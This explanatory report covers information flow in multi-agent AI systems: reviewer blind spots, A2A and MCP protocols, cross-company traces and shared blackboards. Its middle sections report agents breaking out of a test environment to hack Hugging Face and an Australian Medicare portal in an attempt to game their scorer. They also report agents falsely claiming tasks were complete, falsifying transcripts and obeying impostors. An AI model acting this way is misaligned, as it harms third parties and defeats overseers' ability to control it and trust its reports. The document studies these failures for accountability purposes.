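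Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models favour their own text when they act as judges, as Song notes. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested a related problem by placing an identical error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. Tsui measures the resulting "blind spot" as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's answer / success rate with the error in the user's message).

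A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer in 80% of cases when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Appending the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% on average, so they often had the ability to correct the error but did not use it.

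A separate reviewer normally receives the producer's work as a message from outside, so it should avoid much of this blind spot even if it runs the same model and reads the full trace. Tsui's result therefore supports using a separate reviewer, but does not by itself support showing that reviewer less of the trace.

The benefit was also much smaller for errors that models had made themselves. When Tsui presented such errors as someone else's, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of those they had previously left uncorrected. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, found no successful self-correction on general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted language model, but found some when reliable outside feedback was available. A reviewer in a new session has such feedback only if it can run a test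 or open a source.

Using another model reduces the overlap in errors but does not make them independent. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models by a different Kim and colleagues (2025). When two models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Yan is less concerned about shared bias because he thinks it ultimately comes from training, which he assumes is now of high quality.

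Song measured what a second model adds. In the first run, a clean review by Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and a clean review by GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85, or 56.7%. If the two reviews had been independent, the expected share would have been

0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) = 64.1%.

The models therefore tended to find the same errors and miss the same errors, perhaps because some errors are harder for every model.

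The mixed pair still found more than two clean reviews by Claude, which found 42.7%, but that may be because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not statistically significant. Capability seems to matter at least as much as independence, since clean reviews by the cheaper Gemini model scored no better than Claude's.

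The better choice of reviewer may also depend on the material. On the programs, Claude's clean reviews scored 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same view. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 40.7% and Claude 24.5%. A reviewer from another developer can raise false alarms because its knowledge differs. Using a keyword search, Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to such differences, most of them claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

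OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Its reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code. Shared blind spots could explain both gaps, but so could differences in the code or in the bugs people had already identified. The 36% is not comparable with Cognition's two bugs per change, because OpenAI trained its reviewer to raise fewer false alarms even if it missed some bugs.

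### Choosing a view for each kind of error

A reviewer can usually catch slips from the output alone, and leaving out the producer's history avoids the extra length and false alarms it can bring. If the budget allows two reviews, getting one from each of two strong models is reasonable, although Song's results don't show that a mixed pair beats two reviews by the better model.

The reviewer needs the original request and a statement of its purpose to catch departures from the specification and wrong goals. The orchestrator's brief to the producer is a poor substitute because the orchestrator may have misunderstood the request. The reviewer's instructions should also tell it to test the result against the goal, as the chess program illustrates. A builder worried that the request will bias the reviewer could show it the output first and the request afterwards, but none of these experiments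 tested that order.

A reviewer needs access to the sources themselves to detect bad ones. For example, when a clean session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper, it found 15 errors but accepted the reference list without questioning whether the author names were real. Another session, told to focus on the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries.

Dropped conditions are the hardest errors for a clean reviewer to catch, because the output can be complete and consistent without them. None of these experiments planted a condition that one agent had read and failed to pass on, so the advantage of a fuller view for this error is only inferred from the reasoning in the table. A reviewer can reopen the source if it is still available, as with the supplier's price page. If the page has since changed, or the condition came from a conversation with the user, the reviewer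 needs the relevant part of the trace.

Giving the reviewer the whole trace by default would bring back the length and framing that a clean context avoids. A builder could instead let the reviewer search the trace to answer specific questions, such as where the $40 came from and which orders it covers.

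## Agent chains that cross company boundaries

A reviewer can search the trace for the origin of a $40 price only if somebody has the whole trace. A company that runs every agent can usually keep one. When the agents belong to different companies, each company normally stores only its own agents' traces, including the messages they exchanged with other companies' agents.

Suppose the firm that wants 600 units has its purchasing agent ask the supplier's agent for the unit price, instead of sending its own researcher to the supplier's price page. The supplier's agent reads an internal price list and replies "$40". In the original example, a person at the firm could later find the condition about large orders in the researcher's trace. Here, only the supplier has its agent's trace, and the firm would have to ask to see it.

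The supplier has good reasons to refuse. The trace may contain trade secrets, such as the discounts other customers get or the instructions that make the agent work well. It may also contain personal data that privacy law stops the supplier from sharing freely. If the firm blames the supplier for the extra $9,000, the trace could become evidence in a dispute over liability. The firm has similar reasons to withhold its purchasing agent's trace, from which the supplier might learn the highest price the firm would pay.

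### One exchange under the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol, a set of shared message formats that lets agents from different companies work together. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, describes four kinds of object in the protocol: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact. An exchange about the component price would use all four.

The supplier publishes an Agent Card, a file that states who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The card might list price quotations for industrial components as a service, but it would not include the name of the price list that the agent consults.

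The purchasing agent then sends a message, which can contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data. The text might be "What is the unit price of this component?" The protocol sets the message's format but not its content, so the purchasing agent can omit the quantity, as the orchestrator did when it briefed the researcher.

The supplier's agent opens a task with its own ID, a context ID that links related work, a state, a history and any results, which the protocol calls artifacts. While the agent looks up the price, the state is "working". The protocol also has a state for requesting more input, which the agent could use to ask how many units the firm wants. Nothing requires it to ask, and failure to ask was the most common of MAST's five information failures. If it doesn't ask, the state changes to "completed" and the firm receives an artifact containing "$40".

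The firm never sees the supplier's tools, memory, language model or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this principle "opaque execution" and says agents can collaborate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The firm can fetch the task again later, using an operation listed in Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol, but it gets back only what the supplier's agent put into the task.

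Opacity makes the protocol usable between companies that compete or barely know each other, but it also makes omissions harder to repair. An agent inside one company can often reopen the source, but the purchasing agent can't open the supplier's price list, so it has to ask again or find another source. The supplier's agent could return structured data with separate fields for the price and the minimum order, which would make omissions less likely without exposing how the agent works.

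### A tool server under the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data rather than to another agent. The Model Context Protocol (2025) defines a host as the application that runs the language model, a client as a connector inside the host, and a server as a provider of tools or information. The server can belong to another company.

If the supplier offered its prices this way, its server would list a tool, perhaps named `get_price`, with a description and the inputs it takes. The firm's agent would call the tool with the component's name and get a price back. In the current specification, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) project published on July 28, each request also carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. The identity is self-reported and names the client software, but does not prove who runs it.

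When a firm's agent calls a supplier's tool, the supplier's server doesn't receive the conversation that led to the call, and the firm doesn't see the server's code or database. But a tool can require details that a free-text request might leave out. If the supplier makes quantity a required input, the agent has to provide one before it gets a price.

The July specification also removed sessions, which used to group a client's requests. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, a server that needs to link calls now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. This makes servers simpler to run. But if the builder has not added a handle or another identifier, the server's log contains less evidence that several requests came from the same job.

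### When an agent reports to someone else's owner

In an A2A exchange, the status "completed" is the remote agent's own description of its work. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, give a reason to treat such reports with caution. They ran six agents for two weeks on separate virtual machines, with long-term memory, email accounts and access to Discord. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people could also write to it. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail.

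In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of its machine showed otherwise. One agent, for example, disabled its own email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. An owner can discover the contradiction by inspecting the machine, but a company that receives only the agent's message cannot.

The agents also obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as their owners. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study shows that these failures can happen outside a scripted test, but it does not establish how often they happen. It describes eleven selected cases, the researchers deliberately provoked failures, and people initiated most of the agents' actions. All the participants belonged to one research project, so commercial secrecy and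 liability played no part.

*Agents of Chaos* distinguishes the owner from the provider, the company that supplies the language model. Even with a single agent, two organizations can therefore hold different information. The owner has the instructions and the messages, while the provider knows how it trained the model.

### What OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies had not agreed to any exchange between agents, but their records were split like the buyer's and the supplier's. OpenAI had its agents' reasoning and messages, and Hugging Face had the activity on its own servers.

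The table combines OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | |
| June 27 | Responders trace suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
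| July 5–7 | Responders handle a security incident, whose leaders are unaware of the message board's significance; cybersecurity tests resume | |
| July 11–13 | The agents' break-in goes undetected | The agents gain access to production systems |
| July 16 | | Discloses an attack by AI agents, but does not know which model they used |
| July 17 | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
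| July 19 | A security alert starts an investigation, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | |
| July 20 | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts the company | Says it has already replaced two of them, and that an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account appear in its own investigation |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates OpenAI's first contact to July 16, based on a conference talk by the company. Whichever date is right, OpenAI asked whether it was a victim before it knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on July 21.

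The companies made the connection by comparing some credentials, a hostname and an account on another service. Neither had to give the other a full trace. Hugging Face's public disclosure helped because OpenAI learned from it that there was an incident to compare with.

Yet the error was detectable from at least one company's view, if a company's view includes all its records. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. By the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of this material concerned the attack. An ideal reader could have identified the attackers from OpenAI's records alone. Hugging Face's records also contained a strong clue, the OpenAI hostname, although the published accounts do not establish when its investigators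 noticed it.

The boundary between the companies therefore explains only part of the delay. People at OpenAI had seen some of the evidence weeks earlier, but it did not reach the leaders who needed it, or they did not recognize what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some signals could have triggered an earlier response.

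Other organizations found out even later. On July 28, OpenAI reported that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was still notifying the services' owners.

### Different records and different explanations

The two companies could agree on who had carried out the attack before anyone could fully explain why. According to an extract quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The agent's purpose was harder to determine. In a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that "as far as we were able to infer", the agent thought the company might host the test's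 reference solutions. Hugging Face believed the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test.

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found more specifically that the agents were trying to cheat, but seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible and were looking for a way to make an illegitimate result look legitimate.

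Better access does not fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's July 21 disclosure had also described the agents as looking for test solutions. OpenAI already had the traces by then, but was still at an early stage of analysing them.

The agents believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI later reported that its version did not make this check, so the attack could not improve their scores in the way they expected. A full account therefore drew on Hugging Face's record of what happened to its servers, the agents' record of what they were trying to do, and OpenAI's knowledge of how it scored them.

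### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

News of an earlier incident took much longer to reach the affected organization. On June 18 in the United States (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

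Documents that the Australian government released on November 23 give a more detailed chronology. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an article from ACS, Australia's professional association for technology workers, presents it in Australian time.

| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 days | Apparently nobody, although OpenAI had records of the run |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 days | OpenAI |
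| September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours | OpenAI; its email sits unread in a government inbox |
| September 11 to about September 19 | About 8 days | Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and later the national cybersecurity authorities, but not the prime minister's office |

The first two periods add up to 83 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days runs from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 and may have found it slightly earlier. If it did, the first period was shorter and the second longer.

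The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it while reviewing what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI had kept traces of the runs, but that did not mean anyone had read them. The portal's operators had not noticed the breach either, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

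For the next 29 days, OpenAI withheld information, though not necessarily to hide it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating and then provide a detailed account, but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for a complete account makes a message more accurate, but the receiver cannot protect its systems or preserve its own logs in the meantime.

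The email identified the affected service, described what the model had been able to read and write, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. But OpenAI sent it to an address for security reports from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked this inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. Services Australia passed the matter to the national cybersecurity authorities on September 15. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian, the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. A better message would not have shortened these later delays much, because they depended on where it arrived and who had to forward it.

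Using outside contractors can spread the records across more companies. Irregular, a security company, tests models for several laboratories. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack. When a contractor tests a model, the laboratory may know how it trained the model while the contractor knows how it set up the test. If the same fault in a test affected several laboratories' models, only the contractor might be able to see the pattern, but its contracts could prevent it from telling one laboratory about another's results.

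### Identifiers that connect separate records

Companies could connect or share their records in several ways. Each requires somebody's agreement, except where a law compels disclosure.

| Remedy | What it reveals | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trace identifier | Which records belong to the same job | Every company that has to pass the identifier on |
| Agent identifier | Which agent sent a request and, if someone has verified it, who is responsible for the agent | The agent's operator and any organization that vouches for it |
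| Contractual access to logs | Agreed parts of another company's trace | The company that holds the trace, subject to the rights of people whose data it contains |
| Incident report | The reporting company's account of an incident | The reporting company, unless the law requires a report |
| EU AI Act duties | Information for the maker of a high-risk system, and logs for regulators | Suppliers negotiate the terms of a required agreement; regulators do not need consent |

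W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines a short header that travels with each request. The header contains a shared 32-character trace identifier for the whole job and a 16-character identifier for the step that sent the request. OpenTelemetry, an open-source system for recording what software does, can attach the same identifiers to each company's records.

In the purchase example, the firm could give the supplier the shared trace identifier and ask what the supplier's agent had read while preparing the quotation. The supplier could then find the right record among thousands. An A2A task ID would also work between these two companies. The trace identifier is more useful if the supplier's agent consults a third company, because the agent can pass it on with the request.

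The identifier contains no information about the price, so it cannot replace the missing condition. OpenTelemetry's conventions for language models also leave out the text of prompts and answers unless a builder chooses to record it. The W3C standard allows a company that receives a request to start a new identifier for security reasons. The link is then lost unless that company stores both identifiers together.

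Agent identifiers establish who was on the other end of an exchange. A name in a message is not enough, since people in *Agents of Chaos* impersonated an agent's owner. The receiving company needs a credential it can check, and somebody has to keep a register linking that credential to a responsible person or company. With such a register, Hugging Face might have been able to find someone to contact.

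However, neither kind of identifier would have reliably solved the 2026 incidents. OpenAI did not intend its agents to contact Hugging Face, so it had no reason to give them identifiers for doing so, and agents that evade controls might omit them anyway. The OpenAI hostname in Hugging Face's records happened to serve as an identifier. Because identifiers depend on cooperation, they work best for honest mistakes such as the "$40" quotation.

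### Access to another company's logs

A contract could let the firm inspect the part of the supplier's trace that concerns its order. The two companies would have to agree in advance how long the supplier keeps the trace, what it may remove and who may read it. A neutral auditor could read the full trace and report only whether the quoted price applied to 600 units, which would keep the rest of the price list confidential.

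Security logs are especially hard to share. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of an attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material. It then ran an open-weight model on its own computers, and saw an advantage in keeping the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

The work by Wijk and colleagues is an example of negotiated access. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI did not pay them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own investigation process was outside their scope, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The researchers state that OpenAI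 removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

This access let them correct the simpler account of the agents' motives, but not independently establish why the earlier warnings had gone no further. METR has since called for deeper investigations, in which outsiders could run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

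A complete log can also be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators are more likely to notice falsification if they can compare the transcript with the other company's server records, which is another reason to preserve both.

### Incident reports and the EU AI Act

A company can reveal less in an incident report than by giving access to its logs, because it chooses what the report includes. A report can also arrive much sooner, as Hugging Face's did, since a company can report what it has observed before it knows the cause. On September 16, six days after its email to Australia, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends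 to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Security can be a reason to delay a public report, but it is a much weaker reason to delay a private warning to the affected organization.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, and the companies that supply tools, services or components for it to have written agreements. These must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of most free, open-source components are exempt. The agreements give the provider a basis for requesting information, but they do not entitle every company in a chain to every trace.

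The Act's rules on logs are similarly limited. Providers of high-risk systems, and organizations that use them, must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only those under their control. Regulators can request logs from a provider and could in principle combine several companies' records. The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, and they would probably not cover an ordinary purchase of components.

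Providers of high-risk systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. Not every wrong answer or unauthorized access counts as a serious incident. The Act also excludes most research and testing done before a system reaches the market, so it might not cover an internal model like the one that drove the Hugging Face attack.

The Medicare dates show roughly what such a deadline could achieve. If OpenAI had been required to notify Services Australia within 15 days of August 12, the agency would have heard by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. The deadline would not have affected the 54 days before August 12, because a duty to report begins only once someone notices the incident.

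## Shared memory, blackboards and structured handoffs

When one company runs all the agents, confidentiality between firms no longer limits what the agents can read. The builder can let them read the same records, which reduces partial views, or prescribe what each message must contain, which reduces information loss. However, an error or a secret in shared records can reach every agent.

### Sharing the full trace

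In the most open design, the software appends everything any agent reads or writes to a shared text, and every agent reads all of it before its next step. In the purchase of 600 units, the researcher would not have to judge what the analyst needs, because the analyst would have the supplier's price page and could see that the $40 price applies only above 1,000 units.

The amount of text that agents read in a group chat grows quickly with the number of agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each of n agents reads a reply from every other agent, the software delivers n(n − 1) replies per round. That is 20 replies for five agents and 90 for ten.

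A full record also mixes established facts with abandoned plans and failed repairs. In *PatchBoard*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that a later agent may treat any of these as settled. They varied how much of a shared record each agent could read during household tasks in a text-based simulation. The smallest limit they tried gave the highest success rate at the lowest cost. This is consistent with the attention tax, but in KC and Budathoki's programming tests the full trace was the most useful handoff.

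### Files passed by reference

An agent can save its work to a file in shared storage and send only a short description and the file's location. The receiving agent opens the file when it needs the details. Anthropic's 2025 research system used a simple form of external storage for its orchestrator's plan.

Mao and colleagues built DELM, a fuller version for programming. It has no orchestrator, and agents claim tasks from a common queue. When an agent has a usable result, it adds a short entry to a shared log and attaches the files, which the software stores as they were at that moment. Other agents read the new entries when they start, before each new subproblem, before assembling their final program and before submitting it. They can inspect an attached file or copy it into their own work, but the copying tool won't overwrite local changes that it can't account for.

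The agents used this store heavily, copying shared files 5,237 times in 720 individual agent runs. In 80.3% of the runs, the agent fetched a revised version of a file it had already copied. The log averaged under 15,000 tokens by the end of a task. Reading it made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the total cost with Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.7% to 17.7% with GPT-6 Astra.

The table gives average accuracy on two programming tests. Every DELM agent submits its own complete solution.

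| Test and model | One agent | Agent with the vendor's own subagents | DELM, two agents | DELM, four agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7% | 71.7% | 85.0% | 81.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% | 89.2% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3% | 90.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| DeepSWE v1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7% | 50.0% | 88.3% | 90.8% |

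Each test had only ten tasks, with three runs per task, and Mao and colleagues chose the tasks because they take a long time. The 50.0% is weak evidence about lost information, because most of the failed runs timed out or ended without a solution, often while the main agent was waiting for subagents.

The shared log also probably did not account for most of the gain in accuracy. When Mao and colleagues replaced it with direct messages on Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 3.0 percentage points, or about two of 60 submissions, while DELM's full advantage over one agent was 13.3 points. The log had a much clearer effect on speed, since two agents finished 1.54 times as fast as one agent when they used the log and 1.09 times as fast when they used direct messages.

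A file store keeps the original available, which is useful because Liu's chains of notes lost much less information when each writer could return to the full record. But this only helps if the receiver opens the file. If the researcher writes "$40, see the saved price page", an analyst that considers "$40" a complete answer may never look at the page.

### A searchable common memory

A common form of shared memory is a database to which agents add notes, often over many jobs. When another agent needs information, it writes a query, and the software returns the notes closest to it in meaning. To compare meanings, the software converts the query and each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. The agent reads only the notes the search returns, so it can miss others that are in the memory.

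*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a search can miss, although it tested searches of data files, not agents' notes. The systems had to answer questions without being told which files contained the data. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a system that searched for the five closest files identified an average of 22.9% of the files it needed across three benchmarks. When an orchestrator assigned requests to agents that had already studied parts of the collection, the average was 48.2%. Search tools handle tables poorly, so they may do better on written notes.

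In the purchase example, a query about the unit price might return a note with "$40" and miss a separate note about order sizes. Storing the price and its condition in one entry would prevent that.

### The original blackboard

A blackboard is a workspace where agents post partial results for others to build on. The idea comes from Hearsay-II, a speech recognition program that Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues described in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (1980). The program correctly interpreted 90% of test sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

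Its specialists, called knowledge sources, were independent programs, each with a condition for when to act. In one example, a user asks, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" The first program divides the recording into segments of sound and posts them. The segments activate a program that posts likely syllable types, and those syllables activate another that looks up words containing them. Other programs combine words into phrases and predict what might come before or after. Whenever a program posts or changes an entry, another recalculates the entry's credibility on a scale from 0 to 100. A scheduler runs the most promising action next.

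No program calls another directly, so none needs a list of the others. The blackboard also holds competing entries. If the sound could be "till" or "tell", both words stay until the rest of the sentence favours one. A blackboard for the purchase could hold both "$40" and "$55" until an agent posted the quantity. If no agent could detect an error from its own view, all the evidence of it would then be in one place, though some agent would still have to compare the entries.

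The builders of Hearsay-II also learned that some work should stay off the blackboard. Their attempts to make programs post internal steps either failed or slowed the system intolerably.

### Blackboards for language models

Salemi and colleagues adapted the idea to their data-discovery tasks. Before any question arrives, software divides the files into groups and gives each group to a helper agent, which examines some or all of its files and works out how to use them. During a task, the main agent posts a request that describes the data it needs without naming a helper. Every helper reads the request and decides whether it can contribute. If it can, it replies with the relevant files and instructions for loading them. The main agent uses the replies to write a program that computes the answer.

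The table gives average scores across the three benchmarks.

| Model | All files in one prompt | Search for five files | Orchestrator assigns requests | Blackboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 1.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.7% | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.1% | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% |

Salemi and colleagues report that the blackboard made relative gains of 13% to 57% over the best alternative, which amount to 2.0 to 4.5 percentage points. The weakest model had the largest relative gain, improving from 5.0% to 7.9%. The blackboard cost about 1.8 times as much per question as the orchestrator and 2.3 times as much as the search, and took about as long.

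The blackboard design helped in one case where a question required patients' ages and a particular protein score, which were in different files. The blackboard system found both and computed the correct answer, 60. The orchestrator's system used a more general protein measure from the wrong file and answered 74.

According to Salemi and colleagues, the blackboard does better because helpers decide whether they have something relevant, so the main agent need not know who holds what. That would reduce withholding in the same way as HiddenBench's structured protocol, by prompting agents to disclose information. However, the blackboard may also do better because a posted request reaches every helper, while an orchestrator consults only those it selects. The study did not include an orchestrator that sent each request to all the helpers, which would be a fairer comparison.

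A posted request can still leave out the quantity, and a helper with the price page may then reply "$40".

Salemi and colleagues put the helpers' replies on a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that the helpers would not influence one another. This precaution is sensible because agents in the debates of Pitre and colleagues often agreed too early, but Salemi and colleagues did not compare it with a board that the helpers could also read.

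An open record can also keep agents from duplicating each other's work. In one DELM run, two agents designing an optical device independently began adjusting the same five measurements. One read in the log that the other had claimed this work, so it stopped its own search and returned to a different part of the design.

### Fixed fields and enforced permissions

In *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, an earlier description of Hearsay-II, every blackboard entry has the same fixed set of attributes. MetaGPT, a 2023 framework for multi-agent software development, applied a similar idea to language models. According to Bentley, Lim and Ishikawa's *Situating AI Agents in their World* (2025), each MetaGPT agent has a job title and produces a standardized output for the others, and a common environment logs everything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, nevertheless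 classifies MetaGPT's message pool as untyped, meaning that the pool itself does not enforce what kind of content an entry contains.

Zhang and colleagues' PatchBoard system does enforce this. At the start of a task, an "architect" agent writes a schema, a list of the fields that the shared record may contain. The architect also specifies which fields each worker may read or change, and which changes should start each worker.

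A worker reads its permitted part of the record and proposes an edit to named fields. Ordinary software, called the kernel, tries the edit on a temporary copy. If the format, permissions and resulting record are all valid, the kernel applies the edit to the record. Otherwise it logs the reason for rejection and leaves the record unchanged. For example, a worker that extracts facts can add a claim, but only a verifier can change the claim's status.

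PatchBoard solved 84.6% of 630 runs in the household simulation, which covered 126 tasks, each attempted five times with Qwen-plus. Flock, a blackboard framework, solved 61.6%, and LangGraph, which organizes agents in a graph, solved 30.8%. PatchBoard used 45,500 tokens per success and Flock used 64,200, almost entirely because PatchBoard succeeded more often. Multiplying these figures by the success rates gives about 38,500 tokens per run for PatchBoard and 39,500 for Flock.

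Zhang and colleagues inserted 200 faults of each kind to find out which ones the checks prevent. The table shows the share of each kind that entered the shared record.

| Fault | Plain blackboard | Blackboard with structured entries | PatchBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid format | 81% | 23% | 0% |
| Wrong field or type of data | 76% | 18% | 0% |
| Change without permission | 68% | 52% | 0% |
| False claim | 70% | 66% | 43% |

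The kernel blocked every fault it could detect from the form of the edit. False claims still got through, because a false price has the same format as a true one.

### A handoff record for the purchase

For the component price, a builder could require the researcher to complete this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | The component, priced per unit |
| Price | $40 |
| Conditions on the price | Only for orders above 1,000 units |
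| Price if the conditions are not met | $55 |
| Source | Supplier's price page, with its address and the date of reading |
| Not checked | Whether the firm's order meets the conditions |
| Before using the price | Compare the order quantity with the conditions |

The researcher could fill this in without being given the quantity. The analyst, which has the quantity, would compare 600 with 1,000 and get the correct total of $33,000. The software could also reject a record with an empty conditions field, so the researcher has to write either a condition or "none found".

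Suppose the page also mentions a $1,500 delivery charge for orders below 1,000 units. The true cost is then $34,500, but the record has no field for extra charges. A field for "anything else" would help only if the researcher recognized that delivery matters, which it would also have to do when writing a free-text message. The analyst could find the charge through the source field, but it would have no reason to look.

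In Zhang and colleagues' tests, having an agent write a new schema for each task led to higher success than using a fixed one. But PatchBoard's architect writes the schema once, before any worker has opened a source, so it still has to anticipate the delivery charge. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a valid record may give people false confidence.

Results for structured handoffs are mixed. Fixed fields did not clearly improve on free-form summaries in KC and Budathoki's tests, while Sun and colleagues' four-part record worked much better on information the experimenters had chosen in advance.

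### Wrong entries that every agent trusts

If the researcher posts "$40" to a common memory without the condition, the analyst, the writer and the reviewer can all read the same wrong entry, as can agents working on next month's order. DELM shows a mild form of this problem. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with four agents than with two. Mao and colleagues attribute this to agents building less of their own solutions, which makes integration errors more likely and lets a defect in one shared part affect several submissions. On DeepSWE, accuracy also fell with GPT-6 Astra but rose slightly with Claude.

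Deliberately harmful entries can spread too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which hostile text in shared files reached 60% to 80% of agents over up to eight handoffs. *Always-On Agents* cites work in which such text spread more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. It also describes "memory contagion", where biased evaluations stored with old runs influence the agents that later read them. The study it cites for this effect found no share of biased entries small enough to be safe.

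Sharing information by several routes can also protect it. In another experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Systems with a flat layout still completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because the evidence could arrive by another path. A memory that holds only one copy of a fact does not provide another path.

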